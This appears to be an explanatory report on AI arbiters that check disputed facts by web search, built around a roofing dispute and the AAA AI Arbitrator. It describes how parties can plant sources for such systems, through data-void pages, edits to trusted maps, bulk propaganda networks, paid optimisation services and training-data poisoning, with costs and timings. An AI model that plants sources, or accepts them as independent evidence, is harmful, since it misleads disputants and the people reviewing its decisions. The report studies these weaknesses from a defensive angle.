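# Fact-checking by AI arbiters with search, and the planting of sources by disputants

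## What is an AI arbiter that checks facts by search?

An AI arbiter is an AI system that decides a dispute between people, or drafts the decision for a person to approve. Like a human judge or arbitrator, it usually has to work out the facts, which the two sides tend to dispute, before it can apply a contract or a law. An arbiter with search can look up documents that neither side provided and check both accounts against them. But people who expect the search can publish pages that support their account before the arbiter looks.

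In this report, the *arbiter* is an AI system that decides a dispute or proposes a decision, with or without human review. A *party* is one of the sides, with a stake in what the arbiter accepts as true. The *record* is the claims, documents and other evidence that the parties have submitted. *Retrieval* means finding documents relevant to a question, in a fixed collection or on the open web, and giving them to the model to read. A *search agent* is a language model that runs its own searches, reads pages and then answers. *Provenance* is the history of a source: who made it, when, from what, and how it reached the arbiter. A *planted source* is a page or document that a party, or someone acting for a party, created or altered so that the arbiter would find it and accept it as true.

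### The leaking roof

Suppose a homeowner and a roofer are fighting over $50,000. The roofer waterproofed a flat roof with a liquid membrane, a coating that goes on in layers and cures into a rubbery skin. The roof leaked the following winter. The homeowner wants the money for a new roof and the damage underneath, claiming that the product cracks in frost and that the crew applied one coat when the contract required two. The roofer denies both claims.

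The grounds rest on very different facts. If this membrane has a history of cracking in frost, the manufacturer, testing laboratories or other roofers have probably written about it publicly, for reasons unrelated to this dispute. But only a handful of people know whether the crew applied a second coat on 3 March, and most of them work for the roofer. Any records, such as a day sheet, an invoice for more drums of coating or some phone photos, are in the parties' own files.

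### One check, step by step

Suppose an arbiter with search takes up the frost question. The homeowner's claim that the membrane is notorious for failing in the cold is too vague to look up, so the model first splits it into questions that a document could answer. Which product did the roofer use? Down to what temperature does the manufacturer promise the cured coating will stay flexible? Have laboratories or other owners reported cracks? How cold did it get at this address?

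Next the arbiter writes search queries, and their wording affects what it finds. Searching for the product's name with "frost cracks" will mostly bring up complaints, while "low temperature flexibility" will mostly bring up data sheets and test certificates, so a careful arbiter runs both searches.

A search engine or retrieval program then ranks the candidates. One common method turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores the passage by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

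score(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q stands for the query's numbers and d for the passage's. The score is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing and falls towards 0 when they have little in common. Web search engines also use other signals, such as how many other sites link to a page. The cosine score measures whether a passage is on topic, not whether it is true, so a false page about this membrane and frost can score as high as an accurate one.

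Reading takes time and money, so the model opens only the top few results, perhaps five or ten. Lower-ranked pages have no effect on the outcome, however good they are. The model extracts the claims from each page it opens and compares them. Suppose a product's data sheet and a laboratory report both state that it stays flexible down to −20 °C, but three forum posts describe cracks at −10 °C. The arbiter has to determine whether the posts concern the same version of the product, whether something else could have caused the cracks, and whether three different people wrote the posts. The text of a post seldom reveals its provenance.

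The arbiter ends the check with a verdict and its reasons. Typically it finds the claim supported or refuted, or reports too little evidence to decide, and it cites the passages it relied on so that a reviewer or the losing party can look them up. A search agent may search several times before reaching a verdict. If the data sheet mentions a change of formula in 2022, for instance, the agent can search for the older version.

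### What the arbiter may read

Designers of such a system must decide which documents it can access. In a *record-only* design, the arbiter reads only what the parties submitted. It may still need retrieval, because a construction file can run to hundreds of pages, but it retrieves only from that file. If each party receives the other's submissions, each can answer everything the arbiter will rely on. However, the arbiter depends on the parties to expose each other's false evidence. If the roofer submits a doctored data sheet and the homeowner does not know where to find the original, the doctored one goes unchallenged.

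A *fixed trusted collection* adds a library that someone other than the parties chose in advance, such as building codes, product certificates and weather-service data. A party cannot easily plant a page in it. But the library has to cover the question, and somebody has to decide which sources to trust. Even the manufacturer's data sheet, a seemingly obvious choice, comes from a company with its own interest in whether the membrane cracks.

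With the *open web*, the arbiter searches whatever is online that day. This gives it the best chance of finding an obscure report on frost damage, but it also makes it easiest for a party to plant a source, since the arbiter can find a page published last week that the other side has never seen. Designs can also be mixed. For example, an arbiter could stay within the record for private facts and search a trusted collection for public ones.

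### The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator

As of late 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), run a working AI arbiter called the AI Arbitrator. The AAA is a US nonprofit that administers private arbitrations. The system does not search, and a human arbitrator issues every award.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes how the software, the parties and the human arbitrator handle a case. The parties upload position statements, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and each party confirms or corrects the summary. The software then produces an overview of the case with the key issues and a timeline, on which the parties can comment. Next, it drafts analyses of the key issues for the human arbitrator to comment on, and finally a proposed award, which the arbitrator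 can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. The parties see neither the analyses nor the draft award. In the roof case, the homeowner could correct a summary that misstated the claim, but only the human arbitrator could catch a draft that took a photo of a wet grey surface as proof of a second coat.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s AI arbitrator is a record-only arbiter. Under rule R-6(c) of the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, the AI and the human arbitrator "will only consider" the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. The AAA's public accounts of the workflow include no step in which the software consults the web. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* distinguishes the system from a general-purpose chatbot because it works with structured submissions inside a defined process.

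The software has still learned things from outside the file, because the American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained it on past cases. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the number at more than 1,500 construction awards. A rule against opening outside pages can hardly remove a view of roofing disputes that the model picked up in training. Retrieval can also go wrong inside a closed file. The AAA's *Release Notes* of 9 July 2026 report a repaired fault in which the platform did not always retrieve supporting documents correctly, and an open one in which a case page may wrongly indicate that the claimant submitted no position statement. Nobody had planted anything in those cases, but a human reviewer who relies on the summaries can still miss evidence in the record.

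The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened the system on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes without a hearing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). In slides for a February 2026 presentation, *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), its technology chief Diana Didia gave predictability and auditability as the reasons for starting so narrowly. The AAA's *AI Arbitration Explained*, dated 17 July 2026, still limits the service to construction and rules out cases with several parties, large sums or witness testimony. The AAA now offers the service for commercial disputes too, its only extension so far, which must have come in the second half of 2026. The rule confining the arbitrators to the record predates that extension.

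Our roof dispute would probably qualify. It has two parties and a claim for money, and the intake form has included questions about homeowners since the July release. The homeowner would pay $2,500 to file, a twentieth of the sum at stake, and the roofer would have to agree to the procedure. In California the parties could get only a non-binding award. The natural way to settle the question of the second coat is to question the crew, but the procedure has no hearing, so the parties would have to rely on written statements.

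It is hard to tell from outside how well the system decides cases. As of March 2026 it had not issued its first award, partly because both sides must consent to using it, according to another law firm's note, Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AAA advertises cases that finish 20 to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but these figures don't measure accuracy. They also cannot have come originally from live cases, because the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed them to early testing three weeks before the launch. Didia's slides describe an accuracy check against completed cases before launch, with human parity as the benchmark. This is a sensible test of whether the software reads a file the way arbitrators do, but a weak test of whether it would notice a forged document, because the arbitrators in the old cases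 may have missed forgeries too.

### Chatbots and betting markets

Arbiters that do search the open web are used in less formal settings. On the social network X, people who are arguing tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, and ask it who is right. Grok can search both the web and X posts, and it replies publicly. Its answer isn't binding, but it may well decide which side onlookers believe. The posts it reads can include some written by the people in the argument.

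The stakes are higher in prediction markets, where people bet on whether an event will happen and somebody has to rule on whether it did. Polymarket, one of the largest, has relied on a vote among holders of a crypto token when traders contest an outcome. Developers have also built search agents that read the news and propose an outcome, which people can then challenge. Such an agent is an arbiter in the full sense, and the parties are everyone holding a bet. Most of the questions concern public events with plenty of press coverage, so they are much easier to check than a question about a coat of waterproofing.

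### Why a dispute is harder than ordinary fact-checking

Automated fact-checking was developed to check public claims, such as those made by politicians or in viral posts. The checker searches for pages relevant to the claim, most of which existed before anyone thought of checking it. When the same software is used in a dispute, the disputants have anticipated the question and could have planted pages for the search to find.

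Disputants may have weeks to plant sources. If everyone in an AAA case files on the last permitted day, the roofer gets ten business days to answer the claim, the homeowner ten more to submit evidence, and the roofer another ten to reply to it. That makes about six weeks between the filing of the claim and the roofer's main submission, before any extensions. The homeowner has even longer, because the homeowner chooses when to file the claim. In a record-only system, the parties spend this time preparing the file. If the arbiter could search the open web, either side could spend it putting up pages. A party can also rehearse with the AAA's Resolution Simulator, a companion to the AI Arbitrator, which gives a simulated decision based on that party's own submission. The AAA means it for planning and settlement, but any tool of this sort also shows its user which facts the outcome depends on.

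Publishing a few web pages costs little compared with the $50,000 at stake, and a party can win without convincing the arbiter that the pages are true. A journalist who cannot settle a claim can publish "unproven", but an arbiter still has to decide. When the evidence is inconclusive, the arbiter falls back on the burden of proof, which normally lies with whoever brings the claim. If the evidence about frost is evenly balanced, the homeowner loses on that question. The roofer therefore needs only enough conflicting pages to leave the matter in doubt, rather than a page proving that the membrane is sound.

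Planting sources is practicable because most disputed facts appear on only a few pages. Someone who wants to mislead a search about a famous vaccine has to compete with thousands of established pages for the top few places. Perhaps four pages in the world discuss this membrane and frost. If a disputant plants three more, an arbiter that reads the top five of the seven results will open at least one planted page, however the search engine ranks them.

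## Which disputed facts can search settle?

Search helps an arbiter most when somebody outside the dispute has already established the fact and published it. Careful reading probably won't expose the doctored data sheet in the roofer's file because, as Schlichtkrull (2025) points out in *Attacks by Content*, true and false text look much alike on the surface. A search that finds the manufacturer's original can expose the doctored one within a minute, even if the homeowner doesn't know where to look.

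DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how much a published answer helps models check facts. They gave 15 models claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had already rated on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Working from memory, the standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each rating equal weight. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 0.90 when it could retrieve summaries of PolitiFact's articles. The summaries included PolitiFact's rating, so the models were nearly given the answer. An arbiter that finds the official record of a disputed fact is in much the same position. Ordinary web search brought only moderate gains, even though the same articles are online.

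### Accuracy on real claims

AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is the usual benchmark for systems that must find the evidence themselves. It contains 4,568 claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations. For each claim, annotators wrote the questions a checker would need to ask and answered them from web pages that predate the claim. They then chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. Agreement between annotators was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most systems search a stored collection of about a thousand web pages per claim, which includes the annotators' sources and many distractors.

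InFact and DEFAME are two of the best-known systems on this benchmark. InFact works much like the frost check described earlier, with a list of sub-questions and a search for each. DEFAME uses each round of results to choose its next search. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that planted documents can mislead both systems, but nobody was trying to fool them in the tests below.

InFact won the first AVeriTeC competition with a score of 63%, against 11% for the organisers' baseline, according to Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. A claim counts towards this score only if the verdict is right and the evidence is close enough to what the annotators found. The 2025 winner scored 33.17%, according to Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC)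 Shared Task*. The organisers had by then limited teams to open models on a single graphics card, with a minute per claim, and had changed how they graded evidence, so the lower score doesn't show a decline in the field. Under the old grading, the 2025 winner would have scored 41% and the fifth-placed team 49%, according to the winning team's paper, *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). Such scores are useful for comparing systems under one set of rules, but they don't estimate the share of disputes an arbiter would get right.

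Plain verdict accuracy, which ignores the quality of the evidence, is easier to interpret. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists results for several earlier systems. Chen, He and Li (2026) report the highest recent figures in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*. They turned the working guidelines of fact-checkers at the news agency AFP into instructions for DEFAME and called the result SkillCheck.

| Method, on AVeriTeC's development claims | Correct verdicts | Source |
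|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without any evidence | 53.2% | *ClaimCheck* |
| Answering "refuted" every time | 61.0% | label shares in Schlichtkrull and colleagues |
| InFact with GPT-4o | 72.4% | *ClaimCheck* |
| HerO, the 2024 runner-up, with Llama 3.1 70B | 75.2% | *ClaimCheck* |
| DEFAME with four different models | 66.9–73.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| SkillCheck with the same four models | 69.1–76.9% | Chen and colleagues |

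Search added about 19 points to GPT-4o's result. But all the results are less impressive beside the second row, which shows that a program that read nothing and always answered "refuted" would get 61% of these claims right, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look false. An arbiter can't rely on that pattern, since either party may be telling the truth. Results were lower still on the open web. Chen and colleagues tested three models on 199 newer claims, with search restricted to pages that predate each claim, and the best got 62.9% right. All the models in these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest current ones would probably do better.

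Much of the remaining error comes from failing to find the right page. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy above 81.6% when a model receives the annotators' evidence directly, and *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found gains of 14 to 22 points from doing the same. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked 293 claims with one small model, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when they switched from tiny stores of relevant passages to full collections. Letting the model search repeatedly did not recover the loss.

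How much evidence a search finds depends heavily on the queries. For a sample of 20 AVeriTeC claims, Akhtar and colleagues report that searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6. Questions written by a model found it for 9, and questions written by annotators for 16. A long list of queries found it for 19, but the organisers had built the list partly from the annotators' answers, which no arbiter would have. Numerical claims are also difficult. The 2025 winner scored 0.17 on them, compared with 0.40 on claims about events and properties, so an arbiter may struggle with a question about the temperature at which a membrane cracks.

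### Grok against human fact-checkers

People on X asked the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check posts more than 1.5 million times between February and September 2025, according to *@Grok Is This True?*, a study by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand. Renault and his colleagues also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and that the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time.

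So Grok was about as close to the professionals as they were to one another. This is a respectable result for a free service that answers in seconds, but it doesn't establish that Grok was usually right. When experts agree on only three posts in five, either the posts are hard or the rating categories are vague, so agreeing with them is weak evidence of accuracy. Wack and Warren also had a Perplexity model judge 600 records from their own, later sample of Grok's answers. When it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But the two systems may have read many of the same pages, so they could share mistakes.

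Very recent events are harder for search to settle. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how AI-generated footage of fake strikes circulated while people asked Grok what was real.

### Three kinds of disputed fact

Every claim in AVeriTeC had attracted enough attention for a fact-checking organisation to take it up. For the newer test sets, the organisers also removed any claim on which their annotators still disagreed after a second round. Many disputed facts would never get into such a benchmark. How much search can help settle them depends mainly on who recorded the facts and why.

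Search can normally settle disputes about public facts that have many independent records, such as how cold it got near the house last winter. A national weather service, a nearby airport and perhaps some amateur stations all measured the temperature, and none of them did it for the homeowner or the roofer. Some doubt about physics, rather than honesty, may remain, since a roof surface on a clear night can be colder than the air at the weather station.

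**Facts that few sources record.** Whether this membrane cracks in frost is one such fact. Search may find only a handful of pages, so a single mistaken or outdated one can change the arbiter's answer. Search can give the arbiter some evidence and leads, such as a certificate number that the laboratory could confirm, but it will seldom be enough on its own. If $50,000 depends on the answer, testing a piece of the membrane in a freezer would provide better evidence than ten more searches.

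Some disputed facts are known only to the parties, such as whether a crew applied a second coat on 3 March, and no independent source recorded them. If a web page appears to settle such a question, its author was probably there on behalf of one of the parties or heard the story from someone who was. An arbiter should therefore become more suspicious when the web has a precise answer.

Search can still check some details of a private account against public sources. For example, the coating's data sheet might require 24 hours between coats when the roofer's day sheet puts both on the same afternoon, or weather records might show rain all day. Either finding would give the arbiter a specific question to ask the roofer, though neither would prove that the second coat is missing. The direct way to settle the matter is to cut out a small piece of the roof and measure the coating's thickness.

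A single allegation can involve several of these kinds of fact. "The membrane failed because of the cold" depends on the temperature (public), the product's tolerance (recorded by few) and how the crew stored and applied the membrane (private). An arbiter that searches for the whole sentence may find good evidence on the temperature and treat it as support for the rest.

### When the search finds nothing

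If the arbiter searches for reports of frost damage and finds none, how much this counts against the homeowner depends on how likely a report would be if the membrane did crack. Suppose 100 little-known products all crack in frost, but a search can find complaints about only ten of them. The search will find nothing for the other 90, and nothing for nearly all sound products, so an empty result is very weak evidence that a product is sound. If a bestseller on a million roofs cracked in frost, a search would probably find complaints, so finding none would be good evidence that it is sound.

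In an example from Chen and colleagues, finding nothing was informative. The claim was that Amy Coney Barrett had made a particular joke about her seven children during her US Supreme Court confirmation hearing. DEFAME accepted the quotation after finding that she had held up a blank notepad. SkillCheck searched for the words themselves, found no primary source and correctly answered "refuted". The inference was reasonable because such hearings, unlike a roofing crew's work, are filmed, transcribed and widely reported.

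Models often give a verdict when the evidence is too thin to support one. In the 2024 competition, human raters judged claims using the evidence that systems had retrieved. Where the raters found too little evidence to decide, the systems had still answered "refuted" 60% of the time. InFact scored only 0.12 on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence", and no system in 2025 scored above 0.1. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed all the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. Their systems still gave a verdict on 7 to 14% of the claims, perhaps partly from memory.

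Systems also often make the opposite mistake and decline to decide when the evidence is sufficient. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the basic single-search system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could decide. The model already had the complete evidence for 33 of them. Sometimes the model didn't give a verdict, and sometimes the system's automatic checks overturned the one it gave. SkillCheck made a similar error when it required an exact 2020 figure for Nigeria's urban population, although estimates of 53 to 54% were close enough to the claimed 52%. When an arbiter is too cautious to decide a dispute, the party with the burden of proof loses.

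A bare "not enough evidence" therefore doesn't help the parties much. An arbiter should state what it searched for, where and when, and whether it would expect to find a record if the claim were true. On frost, it might report that it found no complaints, but that their absence doesn't count against the homeowner because so few owners of this product write about it online. It should then decide the question on the rest of the evidence and, if necessary, on the burden of proof. The homeowner may still lose, but will at least know that a laboratory test could have changed the result. On the second coat, the arbiter should say that a web search can't answer the question.

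### When search makes the answer worse

A model can judge claims less accurately with retrieved documents than from memory alone. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called RAGuard from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, all rated by PolitiFact, and 16,331 Reddit documents on the same topics. Eight models judged whether the claims were true or false, first from memory and then after retrieving one or five documents. The models were warned that the documents might be irrelevant or wrong, but all eight did worse with retrieval. With five documents, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 74.5% to 68.6% and DeepSeek's R1 from 70.0% to 57.8%, while OpenAI's o4-mini lost only half a point.

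Retrieving more documents did not protect the models from misleading ones. When they retrieved one document, it was misleading for 21.3% of the claims, and when they retrieved five, at least one was misleading for 44.8%. Some of the mistakes were basic. In one case a model mistook an opinion for a fact, and in another it compared a claim about 2010 with a document about the start of the Covid pandemic. An arbiter could easily mix up dates in the same way when reading complaints about a membrane whose formula changed in 2022.

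In a harsher test, the researchers supplied only misleading documents, and every model scored below 50%, worse than chance. This result partly reflects how they chose the documents, because they had labelled a document misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong answer. The ordinary retrieval test doesn't have this problem, but its collection contained only Reddit posts, and the models may have remembered PolitiFact's verdicts from training, so they may have started with correct answers that retrieval could change to wrong ones. A model probably remembers little about an obscure roofing product. A bad page would then have fewer correct answers to change, but the model would also have less knowledge to check the page against.

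People seem to handle the same material better. In a small trial on 64 of the cases, two people with relevant expertise stayed accurate when they saw the documents, and two people without it became more accurate. Four people are too few to settle the comparison, but the results suggest that a careful reader could handle these documents.

Later work suggests the same. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports that models given only the claim did better on a set of climate claims than the top two systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, which both retrieved evidence. Whether search improves a verdict therefore depends heavily on what there is to find, so testing an arbiter on well-documented claims doesn't tell a designer how it will do on frost damage.

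### What independent verification requires

An arbiter that finds a page supporting the roofer's account may report that it has independently verified the account. This is justified only if the roofer did not cause the page's content. A useful test is whether the page would read differently if the fact were different. A weather station would have recorded a higher temperature in a milder winter, whatever the roofer wanted. But a trade-magazine article copied from the roofer's press release would contain the same praise for the membrane even if it had cracked.

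An arbiter can count the same source more than once even when nobody meant to deceive it. Suppose the homeowner wrote an honest forum post about the leak in January, and a local reporter then interviewed the homeowner and published a story. Both texts are genuine, but they repeat the homeowner's own account. If the arbiter treats them as two further witnesses, it counts one person three times. Pages that support neither party directly can also share an origin. If three websites repeat one laboratory report, the arbiter has one source, and it needs to read the report.

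A source can be independent of the disputants and still be unreliable. The manufacturer's data sheet is independent of the roofer if the roofer had no hand in it, but the manufacturer has its own interest in the product. An anonymous complaint may come from a stranger with no stake in the case who has confused two products. Before treating either as confirmation, the arbiter has to consider both where the content came from and how often such sources are wrong.

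Dates help with the first question. AVeriTeC's organisers admit only pages that were online before the claim, and an arbiter could similarly exclude pages that appeared after the dispute began. This would exclude a page written last week for the case, but not the roofer's marketing from 2019, and the homeowner may have started preparing months before filing anything. A party can also steer the arbiter without writing anything, for example by linking to the one favourable laboratory report out of three. The report's content is independent, but the party selected it, so the arbiter should look for the other two.

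If the arbiter doesn't identify its sources, someone who loses an argument can't find out whether the other side wrote the evidence. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers to verification requests named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no support.

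## How do planted sources get in front of an arbiter?

Someone who wants an arbiter to find a false or slanted account can write about something nobody else has covered, alter a source that people already trust, publish pages in bulk, or add the material to the record. The first is the easiest. The cases below from the open web involve journalists, researchers, advertisers and gamblers, not litigants, but they give a fair idea of what planting costs, how long it takes and what evidence it leaves.

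### Writing the only page on a subject

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) reprints part of his account. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were all repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers included a warning that the article might be a joke, until Germain added a line denying that it was satire. The chatbots found the page by searching the web, not through their training data, despite the title of Schneier's post.

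On Scientific American's podcast *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described another page he had written, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the host searched for them during the recording, Google's overview named officers he had made up. A rival journalist, Katie Notopoulos, published an article that named her the champion of a later hot dog contest, but the chatbot still named Germain. Germain guesses that several pages were repeating his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false, which would mean that exposing a planted claim can make it easier to find.

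The hot-dog page had no competition. Google's search-trend graph for the topic was a flat line, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Researchers call such a gap a *data void*, a search term or question on which little or nothing exists, so that whoever writes first supplies the answer. Whether the roofer's membrane cracks in frost is close to being a data void. The term comes from work on ordinary search engines, where users can at least see that the results are few and odd, but a chatbot's answer hides this.

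In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single page is enough to reach a chatbot's answer or source list. They invented 56 topics, such as a claim that small aircraft at an air show are always red, and published one page on each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 31% cited the page, used its content or listed it as a source. The website that hosted the page had the largest effect on whether this happened.

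| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site more than six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| A new site that the researchers had submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| A new site left for search engines to discover | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Asking the question sceptically did not reliably change whether the page appeared, but it made a warning more likely. Across all three tones, only 27% of the answers that cited or used the page expressed any doubt about it. An arbiter that searches using a party's wording is in much the same position as these users, because the party chose the words.

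The percentages measure only how often a page turned up, so they don't show that a careful arbiter would decide a case on it. The topics were also fictitious, so the models had nothing true to find, whereas the membrane has a data sheet.

A second study, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), suggests that planted articles are cited less when they compete with existing pages. The researchers posted articles on publishing platforms that AI search systems often cite, then questioned ten of those systems every day. Eight cited the articles about an invented concept within a week, but only three cited those about an already widely discussed matter of opinion. Once a system had started citing the articles, it did so in 63% of its later answers about the invented concept and 19% of those about the matter of opinion. For an invented product the figure was 36%,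 but the articles' distinctive claims appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers, so a citation doesn't prove that a page influenced what the model wrote.

Planting of this kind is cheap and fairly quick. Guerra and colleagues' whole study, including testing, cost $1,080. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the first citations took between one day and a little over five, although a page on an obscure site may take much longer. On one topic, 40 posts on a self-hosted blog were not cited within a week. Germain's site had little traffic, but it belonged to a working journalist and probably had a history that a new blog lacks. The roofer would have about six weeks under the AAA's timetable, which is plenty of time for a page on an established site to be cited.

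A planted page leaves evidence in the form of a public address, usually a date and sometimes an author's name. Deleting the page removes most of this evidence but may not remove the page's effect. Liu and colleagues took down all their articles after 11 days, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, was still citing the deleted material when the experiment ended four days later. An opponent who followed such a citation would be unable to read the page and rebut it.

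### Changing a source that people already trust

In November 2025, traders on Polymarket were betting on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the 15th. Under the rule, which Polymarket Explorer reproduces, the bet depended on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, so nobody had to find out who held the town. If the map showed any part of one road junction in red by the deadline, the answer was yes, even if Russia later lost the junction.

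Somebody at ISW then changed the map to show a Russian advance. The bet paid out, and by the following morning the advance was no longer on the map. ISW (2025) called the edit unauthorised and apologised for it. Accounts differ on when the edit was made. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* says the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, while ISW says the edit was made on the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, near the 11:59 p.m. deadline.

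Traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and some stood to profit by up to 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. On 18 November, ISW removed a researcher's name from its website. An unnamed source told the magazine that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW would not confirm this. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) reports that Polymarket did not comment. The timing suggests a motive, but these reports don't establish that whoever edited the map had bet on the result.

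In this case, the bet's rule named a map, somebody turned part of that map red, and the bet was settled without any AI system making an error. A search agent that was asked who controlled the junction might have done better, since it could have checked other maps and news reports. Responsible Statecraft notes that when traders complained about a similar change to ISW's map of Kupiansk that October, two rival maps showed no such advance. But an agent might also have deferred to ISW, whose maps journalists and officials use every day. If an arbiter is told to rely on one authoritative source, anyone who can edit that source can influence the outcome.

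Some of Polymarket's rules do allow for mistakes. Under the rule for a bet on another place, Myrne (Polymarket Explorer, *Will Russia enter Myrne by*), temporary glitches or errors in the map do not count, and there is a second map in case the first becomes unavailable. This would help with an edit like the one at Myrnohrad. However, somebody then has to decide whether a change is an error, and Polymarket presumably named a map to avoid that kind of judgement.

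An insider can alter a trusted source without money or preparation, but at considerable personal risk, because the organisation can usually work out who had access and users may have saved the earlier version. An outsider would have to bribe someone or break in, unless the source is open to edits or its web address comes up for sale.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined both of these openings, but in the data used to train models rather than in live search. Vandalism on Wikipedia lasts only a few minutes on average. But developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and the copying program went through the articles in a predictable order. Someone who knew the order could edit an article shortly before the program copied it, and the copy would keep the edit even after volunteers had corrected the live page.

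The other weakness was in image collections that consist only of web addresses. Some of the addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later users downloaded. Carlini and colleagues calculated that a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large collections for $60, and earlier research had found that share to be enough for some attacks. They warned the maintainers of all ten collections they studied, and six adopted a check that the downloaded content still matched the original.

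If an arbiter searches the live web, a false edit only has to last until the arbiter reads the page. On Wikipedia, the other party could find the edit afterwards, because the site keeps a public history of every change. Most websites don't, so the other party might be unable to show what was on the page when the arbiter read it.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests by the company Podqi with about 151 brands. Chatbots showed shoppers sites that imitated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knock-offs in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. Smaller brands seemed to fare worst, perhaps because fake sites have less genuine material to compete with.

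### Publishing in bulk

In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites, known as Pravda, that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a language model whose developers excluded the network's sites from its training data, reports that investigators concluded the network's main aim was apparently to flood AI training data rather than to reach human readers. Flooding training data in this way is known as "LLM grooming". An audit of ten chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

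Other researchers doubt that flooding explains why Kremlin-linked sites appear in chatbot answers. Guerra and colleagues cite work by Alyukov and others, who attribute this to data voids. On this view, a chatbot cites such a site because it found little else on the question.

The best defence depends on which explanation is right. If the network succeeds through volume, its stories should turn up even on subjects that reliable outlets cover well, and a defender would have to block its sites. If it succeeds through data voids, the stories should turn up mainly on obscure questions, and a few good pages could displace them. The audit's figure doesn't settle this, because few others are likely to have written about stories that one network made up. Both explanations could also be true, since 3.6 million articles will cover many subjects that nobody else has covered. And the network's operators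 may well be aiming at training data even if they get most of their results through search.

Even a small business, such as a roofing company, can hire someone to publish a dozen articles. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) is the trade of writing or arranging web content so that AI search systems find, cite and repeat it. Much of it is ordinary marketing. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 providers, whose advertised entry prices ran from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. The services included monitoring chatbots' answers about a client, rewriting the client's material and, in some cases, posting it across many platforms.

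The researchers also bought the cheapest service one Chinese vendor offered, for $14, to promote a field of research they had invented. The vendor put up 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated invented details that had not appeared in any answer before the purchase. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, so it is weak evidence of how often such services succeed, but it shows that someone with no technical skill can get a false claim into an AI system's answer in an afternoon.

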